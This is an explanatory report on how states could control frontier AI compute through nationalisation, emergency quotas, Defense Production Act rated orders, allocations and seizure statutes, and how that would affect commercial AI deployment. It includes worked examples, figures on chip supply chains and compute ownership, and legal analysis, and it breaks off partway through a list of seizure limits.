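# Nationalisation and emergency compute quotas for frontier AI infrastructure, and their effect on commercial deployment

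## What frontier AI infrastructure is, and when a state controls it

Nationalisation is the transfer of ownership of a firm or its assets to the state. An emergency compute quota is more limited. While an emergency lasts, a government reserves part of the available computing capacity ("compute") for state purposes, or caps what other users may take. Either could apply to frontier AI infrastructure, meaning the chip factories, packaging lines, specialised chips, datacentres and power supply used to train and run the most capable AI models. As far as the public record shows, no state has nationalised any of this infrastructure, but several have powers that could apply to it. The effect on customers would depend more on who then decides how the computers are used than on what the power is called.

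Frontier AI infrastructure is used both to train models and to run finished models in response to requests, which is called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of an AI system into a development phase, which includes training, and a deployment phase, in which many copies of the model can run at once. Commercial deployment is inference for paying or public users, as distinct from research and state use. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half for inference. Epoch AI, a research organisation, bases its estimates on company disclosures, analysts' work and its own study of datacentres. A state that took half of OpenAI's compute could therefore, in principle,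 stop the research and training and leave the products running, or do the reverse.

### The supply chain from design to customer

The supply chain starts with chip design. Four American companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and China's Huawei design most of the world's accelerators, the chips built for the calculations that AI models need. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Most designers send their designs to another company's fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers.

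For nearly all leading AI chips that fab belongs to one company, TSMC, and most of its plants are in Taiwan, with others in progress in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Huawei, which US export controls have cut off from TSMC, relies on a separate manufacturing chain. TSMC's share of the whole contract chipmaking market, which includes chips for phones and cars, is lower and varies with the definition of that market:

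- Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026) gives TSMC 75% in the third quarter of 2026, Samsung 6% and the Chinese company SMIC 5%.
- TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% for the quarter before, with no free capacity on the lines that make AI server chips.
- Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects 44% for 2026, in a wider market that also counts companies making chips of their own design.

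TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on a wafer.

A finished accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and expensive, and a packaging step that joins the memory to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of this memory. TSMC does the packaging with a process called CoWoS, which places the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon take roughly 80–85% of the CoWoS supply, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and the three memory makers have effectively sold out. In March 2026 Zeng put TSMC's packaging target at 125,000 wafers a month.

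Epoch AI also estimates that the same four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge processor wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones, PCs and networking equipment need such wafers too, so an emergency order at the fab could displace phone chips before it affected other AI buyers. An order for memory or packaging would displace almost nobody except other AI buyers. This difference is likely to narrow as newer AI chips take a larger share of the advanced production lines.

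The computing power of the accelerators sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, equal in computing power to 2 million Nvidia H100s, the 2022 flagship chip that serves as a common unit for compute. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's total stock roughly tripled in 2025. At that pace, a government that took every installed accelerator but no new deliveries would hold about a third of the total a year later.

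Most accelerators are in American datacentres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share of AI compute since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 datacentres of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times the number in any other country. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest AI site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

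Ownership is about as concentrated as location, but the owners and their machines are not always in the same country. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but American companies also build datacentres abroad. A government may therefore have authority over a machine because of where it stands, over its owner because of where the company is based, or over both. Legal title can also be complicated, because developers and outside investors own some sites jointly with the technology company and other sites serve as collateral for loans, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The dataset assigns chips to "China" when a company based there bought them, which does not mean that the Chinese state owns them.

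Every site needs electricity, from a utility's grid or its own generators, so the owner of the power supply may be neither the datacentre company nor the AI developer. A single accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and by late 2025 AI datacentres had a total power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Since mid-2024 the record for the largest single site has doubled every ten months. Phillips Robins et al., in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the returns on new datacentres and found that the wait for power affects them more than energy prices or tax incentives do. Whoever controls the supply can delay a datacentre or shut it down, but that control does not let them choose which jobs it runs.

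That choice happens in the cloud software, mainly in the scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A state that nationalised OpenAI would acquire staff, models and rental contracts, but hardly any chips. If it nationalised a cloud company instead, it would have the chips but not necessarily the right to run customers' models on them.

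At the model link, Epoch AI estimates the compute that five developers used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

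The five leading developers all have American owners. Together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest likely goes to systems that select posts and advertisements, smaller developers, openly available models, and work such as image generation and biology. A quota on only the five leading developers would not cover these other uses, while a quota on all AI compute would cover a good deal of business unrelated to frontier models.

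Customers come last in the chain. OpenAI's products alone have around one billion users. Some customers deal with the developer directly, and others use the same model through a cloud company's service. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that in the second case the developer may have no operational control over the machines. Without that control, the developer could not move them to other work, so a government would have to order the cloud company to do it.

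No state has the whole supply chain on its territory. The United States has most of the chip design, the datacentres, the cloud providers and the leading developers, but it depends on Taiwan for fabrication, on South Korea for much of the memory and on the Netherlands for one essential type of machine. American emergency powers are therefore strongest over chips that already exist.

### The range of interventions

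In rough order of legal strength, a government can impose or acquire the following:

1. **Reporting duty.** The owner must tell the state what capacity it has and who uses it, and keeps every decision about that use.
2. **Priority-rated order.** The supplier must accept the state's order and fill it before its unrated orders, as the US can require under the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets the President direct private industry for national defence.
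3. **Compute quota.** The state reserves a share or amount of compute for its own purposes, or caps other uses, whatever orders the owner already has.
4. **Temporary state management.** Officials or their appointees run the site for a period, while title stays with the owner.
5. **Shareholding.** The state acquires part of the company, along with any votes, board seats or vetoes that come with the shares.
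6. **Full ownership.** Title to the company or its assets passes to the state, normally in return for compensation.

Governments can combine these measures, and the argument that they will do so without taking full ownership is called soft nationalisation. A measure's position on the list does not reliably show how much customers would notice it. A state holding of a tenth of a company's shares, without special rights, may change nothing in its datacentres, whereas a quota, which ranks lower on the list, could take a third of the machines overnight.

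### Friction and control

A more useful distinction for customers is between friction and control, which are working labels rather than legal terms. An intervention is *friction* if it adds cost, delay or uncertainty but the owner still decides which work runs. It is *control* if the state decides which work runs, can enforce that decision and can check that the owner has complied. Four tests help to tell them apart.

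One test of state control is who chooses the next workload, meaning the next job the machines run, such as a training run or a stream of customer requests. If the owner's staff still decide what starts when a machine becomes free, the state has at most influenced their decisions.

**Can the owner refuse or substitute?** An owner who cannot refuse the state's demand for compute may still be able to offer older chips, a different site or a later date. The more freedom the owner has to do this, the more the arrangement resembles an ordinary commercial contract.

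**Can the state verify compliance?** *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that cloud providers can probably distinguish large-scale training from inference and measure how much compute a job has used, without looking at customers' confidential code or data. They can do this largely from billing and technical records they already hold, but they would need access to the code and data to learn finer details, such as the type of training data. A ministry could therefore check that a provider had set aside 30% of its accelerators, but would find it much harder to check that they were used for the intended purpose. The paper also lists resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. Where the cloud provider and the AI developer are the same company, the state would depend on records kept by the firm it was checking.

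The commercial effect depends partly on how long the arrangement lasts. A week of state priority may only postpone a training run, but an open-ended arrangement changes what customers can sign contracts for.

An arrangement counts as control only if it passes all of the first three tests. The fourth shows how much that control matters. Control can also be partial. Under a verified quota of 30%, the state controls 30% of the machines. The owner still runs the other 70%, where the quota causes friction through less capacity, longer queues and probably higher prices.

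Ownership does not settle any of the first three tests, as two invented cases show.

**Example: state ownership without control**

A datacentre company with 40,000 accelerators goes bankrupt, and the finance ministry buys it to protect the banks that lent to it. The ministry keeps the managers, asks for annual accounts and a dividend, and gives no instructions about customers. Months later, the health ministry asks for capacity to run a medical model. The managers reply that no machines are free until spring and offer a place on the waiting list.

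A state may own every chip in a data centre while the managers choose the workloads and have just refused a ministry's request, and the accounts do not show what the machines were doing. By these tests the state has no control, and the site's commercial customers have probably noticed no change.

**Example: state control without ownership**

A second company keeps its shareholders, its board and ownership of its site. An emergency order requires it to schedule jobs using a priority list that a ministry writes and updates. When the ministry submits a job, the scheduler pauses any lower-ranked work, including a paying tenant's chatbot. The company's engineers cannot override the list, and the ministry receives an hourly log of every job. The order lasts 90 days, and the ministry may renew it.

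The ministry chooses the work, the owner cannot refuse it, and officials can use the log to check the result. Ownership has not changed, and the ministry may even pay the usual hourly rate, but for the tenant this is far more serious than the nationalisation in the first example.

Private companies already use datacentres they don't own. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from SpaceX, a competitor that kept ownership of the site. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

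### What may count as an emergency

Each law sets its own conditions for emergency powers, but four kinds of event are the most plausible triggers. The first is war, including a war elsewhere that interrupts supplies. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, following the war in Iran, could slow the expansion of datacentres without derailing it, and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply. The second is a major cyberattack that disables datacentres or requires large amounts of compute for the defence. The third is a chip shortage, which can happen without any hostile act. High-bandwidth memory is already in short supply, and Epoch AI reports that the shortage may last through 2027. The fourth is a dangerous AI system, which a government might want to switch off or prevent someone from training.

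These events call for different powers, because a state may need compute itself or want to stop others using it. Sastry and colleagues similarly distinguish allocation, which steers compute towards chosen uses, from enforcement, which prevents forbidden ones. They argue that compute suits both purposes better than data, algorithms or trained models, because large clusters are hard to hide, their capacity can be counted, and an owner can physically deny access to a chip.

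A government that needs compute for a war or cyber defence can manage with part of the supply, but it needs a working site with suitable chips, staff who know the systems and software that can run its jobs. Priority orders and quotas suit this purpose, and customers lose roughly as much compute as the state takes.

A government could stop a dangerous system without this expertise by having the power cut. The difficulty is that the forbidden work could continue at any site outside the order. According to Epoch AI, more than a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States. Detection is also limited. Epoch AI's public database, which relies on satellite images and permits, covers 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute. A reporting duty would give a government a fuller picture only of its own territory.

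The consequences for customers also differ. A ban on a particular training run could leave every existing product online, and work by Heim and colleagues suggests that providers could distinguish training from running those products. If the dangerous system is a model already in public use, the order would have to end its commercial deployment, even if spare chips were available.

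## Evidence from statute: US priority orders and compute allocation

In the United States, priority-rated orders for compute and compute quotas would both rest on Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA). The main powers are in section 101(a), which the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* prints as 50 U.S.C. 4511(a). The President can:

- require a company to perform orders that he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before it performs any others
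- require any person he finds capable of filling such an order to accept it
- allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in the manner, on the conditions and to the extent that he considers necessary or appropriate.

The first two powers make up the priorities authority, which applies to one order at a time. The third is the allocations authority, which can apply before anyone has placed an order and is the one a compute quota would need. Congress added the word "services" to it in 1991, which matters because a customer who rents accelerators by the hour is buying a service, while the datacentre itself is a facility.

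Neither authority depends on a declared emergency. Section 101(d) requires agencies to write rules for both emergency and non-emergency conditions. The priorities authority excludes employment contracts, so the President could use it to make a cloud company run a job but not to force the company's engineers to work.

### When the President must make findings

Under Section 101(b), the President may use these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he makes two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without dislocating normal civilian distribution badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

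The statute requires these findings only for control of "general distribution", and an order that puts one department's job ahead of a company's other work does not control general distribution. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, treats the findings as a precondition for any use of Title I, which the statute's wording does not support.

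Under section 101(c), a separate power over energy supplies, the President needs findings before requiring priority performance of orders or controlling distribution. The findings condition in section 101(b) mentions only distribution. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress amended section 101(b) in 1953 to keep both authorities for defence production while generally ending their use in the civilian market. Like section 101(b), the Commerce Department's regulation requires findings only before an allocation that would control civilian distribution.

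Section 101(b) therefore requires findings only when the government controls the civilian market. A rated order for 20,000 accelerators needs no findings, and reserving capacity for defence orders at a few cloud providers probably needs none either. An order that ranked civilian customers across the whole cloud industry, or capped commercial inference nationally, would be much closer to the kind of control that section 101(b) restricts.

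Section 101(b) refers only to "material", because Congress left it unchanged when it added "services" to section 101(a). A government lawyer could therefore argue that cloud computing is a service, and that the President can control its civilian distribution without the findings section 101(b) requires. The Covid-19 precedent weakens that argument, because in March 2020 President Trump made the findings for health resources and authorised the Health Secretary to control civilian distribution of materials "including applicable services". A cautious administration would probably make findings for compute too, particularly while high-bandwidth memory is scarce enough to support them.

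### Which department would issue the order

Executive Order 13603, of March 2012, divides the President's Title I powers between departments according to the type of resource. Part 700 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which sets up the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, lists the division:

| Resource | Department |
|---|---|
| Industrial resources | Commerce |
| All forms of energy | Energy |
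| Health resources | Health and Human Services |
| Food and farm resources | Agriculture |
| Civil transportation | Transportation |
| Water resources | Defense (Army Corps of Engineers) |

Chips and rented compute fall outside the specialised categories, so the Department of Commerce most likely has authority over them. The Department of Energy has authority over the electricity that runs a datacentre. A government that wanted to reserve both the machines and their electricity would need both departments to act.

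Part 700 does not apply to communications services covered by a separate 2012 executive order on emergency communications. A cloud company might argue that this order covers some of its network services. Renting accelerators to train a model does not look much like a communications service, so the argument would probably fail.

Commerce authorises other agencies to rate their own orders for approved programmes, so it does not have to approve each order. NDIA, a defence industry association, describes the Defense Department as having this authority. Most rated orders for compute would probably come from the Defense Department or its contractors. In 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs the system, widened the permitted reasons for a rated order to include homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection or restoration of critical infrastructure.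 Those reasons would cover an order for compute to defend the electricity grid against a cyberattack.

### How a rated order works

A rated order is rated either DO or DX. DO orders take precedence over unrated orders, and DX orders take precedence over both. Orders with the same rating rank equally. A Commerce directive, which is a form of allocation, can outrank even a DX order if its terms provide for that.

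The order must include a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), an authorised signature, and a statement that it is a rated order for national defence use. The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order. For an emergency preparedness order that needs faster action, the buyer can shorten the deadline to as little as six hours if the hazard has already occurred, or 12 if it is imminent.

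The supplier cannot charge the state more for a rated order than it charges for comparable unrated orders, and it must offer comparable terms. It must also reschedule other work, but only as far as needed to meet the rated order's delivery dates, so a rated order does not always delay other customers.

**Grounds for refusal**

Section 700.13 of the regulation sets out when a supplier must reject a rated order and when it may. A supplier must reject an order if it cannot meet the delivery date, and must offer the earliest date it can meet. A conflict with unrated or lower-rated work does not justify rejection, so a cloud provider cannot refuse a rated order because commercial customers have booked all of its machines.

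Unless Commerce directs otherwise, a supplier may reject a rated order if:

- the buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment
- the order is for an item that the company does not supply, or a service that it does not perform
- the company has the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years
- the buyer makes the item or performs the service itself, unless the buyer is the US government
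- filling the order would break another rule or order that Commerce has issued under the DPA or related statutes.

Under the own-use ground, an AI company that runs accelerators only for its own models, and has rented none of them out for two years, could reject a rated order for that hardware. A developer may also be able to reject a rated order for a model that it uses internally and has never offered to customers.

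A company that has sold some capacity must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of its production that it sold in those two years, whichever is greater. If a company rented out 5,000 of its 50,000 accelerators last year and now has 200,000, it would probably have to accept orders for up to 20,000, because a tenth of its present stock is more than the 5,000 it rented out.

**Passing the rating to suppliers**

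A company that needs something from a supplier to fill a rated order must place that order with the supplier under the same rating. The regulation gives the example of a manufacturer that has a rated order for a navigation system and needs semiconductors for it. *Extension of priority ratings*, in the government's online edition of the regulations (eCFR), shows that this duty was still in force in June 2026. The duty passes from contractor to subcontractor along the supply chain and covers services as well as parts.

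A rated order for AI services could displace customers at a company that never dealt with the government. If the Defense Department placed a rated order with Anthropic for access to Claude, and Anthropic needed more compute to fill it, Anthropic would have to place rated orders with its cloud providers. Those providers might then take machines away from other customers.

This chain has limits. A buyer may not use a rating to get more than it needs, or to get it sooner than necessary. It must also have specific authority to use a rating to buy production equipment or items for expanding a plant. Accelerators in a datacentre arguably count as such equipment, so a cloud provider could not assume that a rated order for compute would move it up Nvidia's waiting list. Without that authority, the provider would have to take the capacity from machines it already has, and so from its customers. The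 ratings would probably also have no force outside US jurisdiction, so they would not bind the fabs in Taiwan that make most leading AI chips.

**Penalties and protection from claims**

Wilful violation is a crime. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies* (2020) gives the maximum penalty under the DPA as a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a cloud company, but its managers have reason to take the prospect of prison seriously. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies*, the government can also ask a court for an injunction compelling the company to comply.

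Under section 700.90 of the Code of Federal Regulations, nobody is liable for damages or penalties that result directly or indirectly from complying with an order, even if a court later declares the order invalid. A customer that lost a month of training time because its cloud provider complied could not recover that loss from the provider. It might still get a refund for hours it had paid for but never received, since a refund is not clearly damages or a penalty. Cloud contracts would have to specify whether such refunds are owed.

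This protection also makes a provider less likely to resist an order, because the provider faces criminal penalties for wrongly refusing but no damages claims for wrongly complying. The customers who lose their machines have more reason than the provider to challenge the order, although it was not addressed to them.

### The three forms of allocation

Commerce can issue three kinds of allocation order, according to the eCFR's *Allocation Actions*. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. A directive requires a company to take or stop a particular action. An allotment sets the maximum quantity of a material, service or facility that may go to a particular defence use.

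A set-aside is the closest of the three to a compute quota that reserves a share of the machines for the state. A cap on commercial use would need a directive, because an allotment limits only defence uses. Directives can require a company to reduce production, stop using a facility for a particular purpose, or divert it to another. On its face, that wording could cover an order to stop a dangerous training run as well as an order to start a military one. The government would still have to show that stopping the run promoted the national defence, and no court appears to have considered using a directive this way.

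Commerce may use allocation only if rated orders cannot secure enough supply, or if relying on them would severely disrupt normal economic activity for a prolonged period. It must first prepare a plan that states the percentage or quantity allocated to each purpose, the start and end dates, and the likely effect on the civilian market. It must spread the burden fairly among suppliers and may not make any of them give up a disproportionate share of that market. It also may not ration at the retail level, which would probably rule out an order that decided which individual subscribers could use a chatbot.

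A company cannot reject an allocation order on the grounds that apply to rated orders. For example, it could reject a rated order for its private cluster because the cluster is only for its own use, but it could not reject a directive covering the same machines on that ground. If it cannot comply fully with an allocation order, it must tell Commerce why and comply as far as it can.

### Example: two rated orders at a full cloud provider

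A cloud provider has 100,000 identical accelerators, and unrated customers have booked all of them for the spring. On 1 February a defence agency places a DO order for 20,000 of them for 90 days from 1 March. A week later another agency places a DX order for 10,000 over the same 90 days.

1. The provider has 15 working days to answer the DO order. It rents out accelerators as a business, so it cannot claim that it does not perform the service. The full order book is no excuse either, because every booking is unrated. It accepts.
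2. The provider withdraws 20,000 accelerators from unrated customers with effect from 1 March. The regulation does not rank those customers against one another, so the provider chooses who loses. It may protect its largest tenant, share the loss equally, or cut its own research first. It then has 80,000 accelerators left for unrated work.
3. The DX order arrives, and the provider has 10 working days to answer. A DX order outranks a DO order, but the provider does not take machines from the DO customer while unrated work can still give way. It withdraws another 10,000 from unrated customers and fills both orders in full.

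| Accelerators held by | Before the orders | After the DO order | After the DX order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DX customer | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| DO customer | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Unrated customers | 100,000 | 80,000 | 70,000 |

The DX rating makes a difference only when suitable machines run short. Suppose both agencies need a hall approved for secret work, and the hall holds only 25,000 accelerators. The DX customer gets 10,000 and the DO customer gets 15,000. The provider must tell the DO customer at once that it cannot supply the remaining 5,000 on time, and give a new date. If the customer objects, it can ask Commerce to intervene.

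The priority rules do not prevent a third agency from ordering the remaining 70,000 accelerators. Commerce may switch to allocation if such orders would cause severe and prolonged disruption, but the regulation does not require it to.

**What a set-aside would change**

Suppose instead that Commerce expects the two orders and issues a set-aside for 30,000 accelerators from 1 February. The provider's customers lose those accelerators on that date, a month earlier than in the previous case, although there is no state job to run on them yet. When the DO and DX orders arrive, the provider fills them from the reserved accelerators without displacing anyone else.

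If the agencies order only 12,000 of the 30,000 set aside, the other 18,000 stand idle unless the terms of the set-aside allow the provider to rent them out in the meantime. If they order 40,000, the provider may still have to take 10,000 from its customers. The set-aside must include an explanation of how it relates to rated orders, so Commerce could settle both points in advance.

The fairness rule could also reduce what this provider loses. If four competitors of the same size can do the work, Commerce could reserve 6,000 accelerators at each of the five companies, and this provider's customers would lose 6,000 instead of 30,000. Rated orders have no such rule, so an agency can place one with whichever capable supplier it prefers.

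In both versions the provider still decides who uses the other machines. A directive could remove that choice, for instance by requiring the provider to suspend training runs before it touched customer-facing inference. (The effect on prices and queues depends on the size of the quota, and a later section calculates it.)

### Existing and new products

These rules are designed for cases where the state wants something the company already sells. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) examines cases where it wants something else. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was writing after the Defense Secretary threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic over limits on military use of Claude. He draws on James Baker, a Syracuse University law professor and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces.

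Neither disputes the basic priority power. Rozenshtein compares a rated order for model access to moving to the front of the queue for Anthropic's API, the interface customers' software uses to send requests to the model. The government would get the same product as everyone else, only sooner. The government already uses the priority power regularly for defence purchases, including software and IT services.

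The dispute is over whether the government can compel companies to supply things they do not ordinarily make. Baker reports that the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency have taken the view that it can. He thinks such a duty "ought to be clearly stated in the law", and he finds no clear statement of it.

**The government's best reading**

The government can argue that Section 101(a) lets the President compel a company to do work it has never offered, because the section covers any person he finds "capable" of performing an order. The allocations authority goes further, since it lets him allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. On this reading, Claude without Anthropic's usage restrictions is the same model with the same weights (the numbers that training produces), and the government is changing only the conditions of supply.

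The DPA's definition of services also helps the government, because it includes developing critical technology items. The government could describe even retraining a model as such a service. If a company relies on the regulation's grounds for refusal, the government can reply that they apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce".

**The companies' best reading**

The companies can reply that a power to put one order ahead of others applies only to a business that takes such orders. The regulation supports this argument by allowing a supplier to reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Anthropic could argue that its usage restrictions are part of the service, so Claude without them is a product it does not sell. It could also argue that the restrictions are regular terms of sale that the buyer refuses to meet.

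They would also rely on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise an agency's use of vast economic or political power. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The doctrine is less useful against the DPA than against most statutes because Congress plainly intended the Act to compel companies. It becomes more useful the further a demand goes beyond priority access to an existing product.

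The companies have their strongest case against forced retraining, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product than an existing model offered on different terms. Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one of which a magistrate judge in New York rejected. The government would have a better legal basis for retraining, because the DPA grants an express power of compulsion and the law behind the Apple cases did not. Forced retraining would also raise the unsettled free speech question of whether a developer's training decisions are protected editorial choices.

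Rozenshtein thinks both sides have serious arguments about the removal of contractual restrictions, but that the broad allocation language arguably favours the government. He and Baker also stress that the broader powers are largely untested. The government has barely used the allocations authority since the Korean War.

Most demands for infrastructure would avoid this dispute. A cloud company that rents accelerators to the public already performs the service, and a government order for the same machines on the usual terms changes only which customer is served first. The companies' best reading gives it little help there, but would help more if the government wanted something the company does not offer, such as a private cluster, a new secure facility, or engineers to adapt a military program to unfamiliar chips. The government's power over models is therefore less certain than its power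 over the computers that run them.

Baker observes that a power can produce an agreement without being used, so the threat of an order may be enough. A company that received a disputed order would probably comply under protest, because refusal could be a crime, and immediately ask a court to suspend the order.

### Whether the law is still in force

Most of the DPA, including section 101, was due to lapse on 30 September 2026. According to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), the President signed a stopgap law on 2 September that funds federal agencies through 11 December. A funding law extends the DPA only if Congress includes a provision to do so.

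The continuing resolution that Trump signed almost certainly extends the Defense Production Act (DPA). Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's 2 August draft, *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), replaces "September 30, 2026" in the DPA's expiry clause with "December 11, 2026". The Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September shows that the final bill kept a Division B with the same title as the draft. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities that the signed law extends. Title I of the Act therefore remains available until 11 December 2026, an extension of 72 days. Congress extended the Act by five years in 2014 and by six in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

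At the end of November, Congress still had not agreed on what would follow the stopgap. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another temporary measure appeared inevitable and that the White House had suggested one running to 31 March. That measure would also need its own provision to extend the DPA.

Under a separate 1975 law, the energy authority in section 101(c) continues even if the rest of the DPA expires. After making the necessary findings, the President could still direct scarce equipment, such as turbines, towards maximising domestic energy supplies. That might delay a datacentre waiting for the same equipment, but the authority would not let him reserve accelerators.

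### What H.R. 7688 would change

The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688), a longer-term replacement now before Congress, would extend the expiring provisions to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but as of 13 August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

The bill would allow certain uses of Title I only in response to one of three events:

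- a national emergency that the President has declared
- a natural disaster that he has declared under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law
- a public health emergency, as determined by the Health Secretary.

The Congressional Research Service reads this as a condition on the whole of Title I. The bill's text is narrower, because it places the emergency condition in section 101(b), alongside the existing findings requirement. That section restricts only control of general distribution in the civilian market. The President would need both the existing findings and a qualifying emergency to impose such control, which could last no more than a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days after a report to Congress.

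Ordinary rated orders, including the two in the example, would remain lawful without an emergency, but the President would have to consider them "necessary" to the national defence, because the bill deletes the words "or appropriate". The bill would also raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000. Another clause would let agencies waive or revise their own regulations to buy critical technologies faster. If those technologies include AI, an agency might be able to set aside some of the refusal grounds and planning duties that now protect suppliers and their customers.

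The emergency condition would be a real change for a national cap on commercial compute, but the President could satisfy it himself by declaring a national emergency over an event such as a foreign war, a cyberattack, a chip shortage or a dangerous AI system. The time limit would probably constrain him more, since he could not keep such a cap for more than about 18 months.

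## Evidence from statute and the courts: seizure and ownership in the United States

Title I of the DPA lets the President decide whose job a datacentre runs first, but the owner keeps the site. Seizure gives the government possession of the site or title to it. US law gives the President a few narrow ways to take possession and almost none to take title, and Congress wrote none of them with AI in mind.

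### The requisition power that lapsed in 1953

The DPA itself used to allow seizure. Title II of the 1950 Act let the President requisition equipment, supplies and component parts, along with the materials and facilities needed to make or operate them. He first had to find that the need was immediate, that no other source of supply could meet it, and that he had exhausted every other means of getting the property on fair terms.

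Title II of the DPA would have covered accelerators, because they are equipment, and probably a fab's machines too. Congress let the title lapse in 1953 and has not replaced it with anything as general. A President would need a new act to requisition accelerators under the DPA today.

### What the remaining statutes cover

Four other laws come closest. None mentions computing, so the last three columns are judgements about how a court would probably read each law.

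| Law | Trigger | Fab | Datacentre | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military Selective Service Act, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | A company refuses or fails to fill an order for the armed forces | Yes | Doubtful | Very doubtful |
| Title 10, 10 U.S.C. 4882 | War or imminent war, and a company refuses an order | Yes | Doubtful | Very doubtful |
| Communications Act, section 706 | A proclaimed war or threat of war (for radio, any national emergency) | No | Network links, perhaps | No |
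| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Only with a foreign interest | Only with a foreign interest | Only with a foreign interest |

**The plant-seizure statutes**

Under both plant-seizure statutes, the government may take a plant only if the company fails to fill a government order. One of them, the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, requires no war or emergency. The President can order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or for the former Atomic Energy Commission. The company must put the order ahead of all its others. If it refuses, misses the deadline or delivers the wrong quality, the President can take immediate possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and have any agency run it to produce what he ordered. The company keeps title and receives rent. Wilful refusal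 carries up to three years in prison.

The seizure power in Title 10 of the U.S. Code is in section 4882, *Industrial mobilization*, which Congress renumbered from 2538. It applies only in war or when war is imminent, and the section does not define "imminent". It covers any plant that makes "necessary supplies for the armed forces" or that the government thinks the owner could readily convert to make them.

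A fab in the United States fits both descriptions, because chips are articles and a fab manufactures them. A datacentre mostly sells a service, and neither statute mentions services. The government could argue that a training run produces a model and that a model is an article. The owner would reply that Congress had physical goods in mind when it passed the first of these provisions in 1948, and that it added "services" to the DPA in 1991 but not to these statutes. The owner probably has the better argument, although no court appears to have considered it.

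Three details make these powers weaker against AI companies than they first appear:

- The government can seize only a facility that the refusing company owns or operates. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware, so if either refused an order, the government could not respond by taking an Amazon or Microsoft datacentre.
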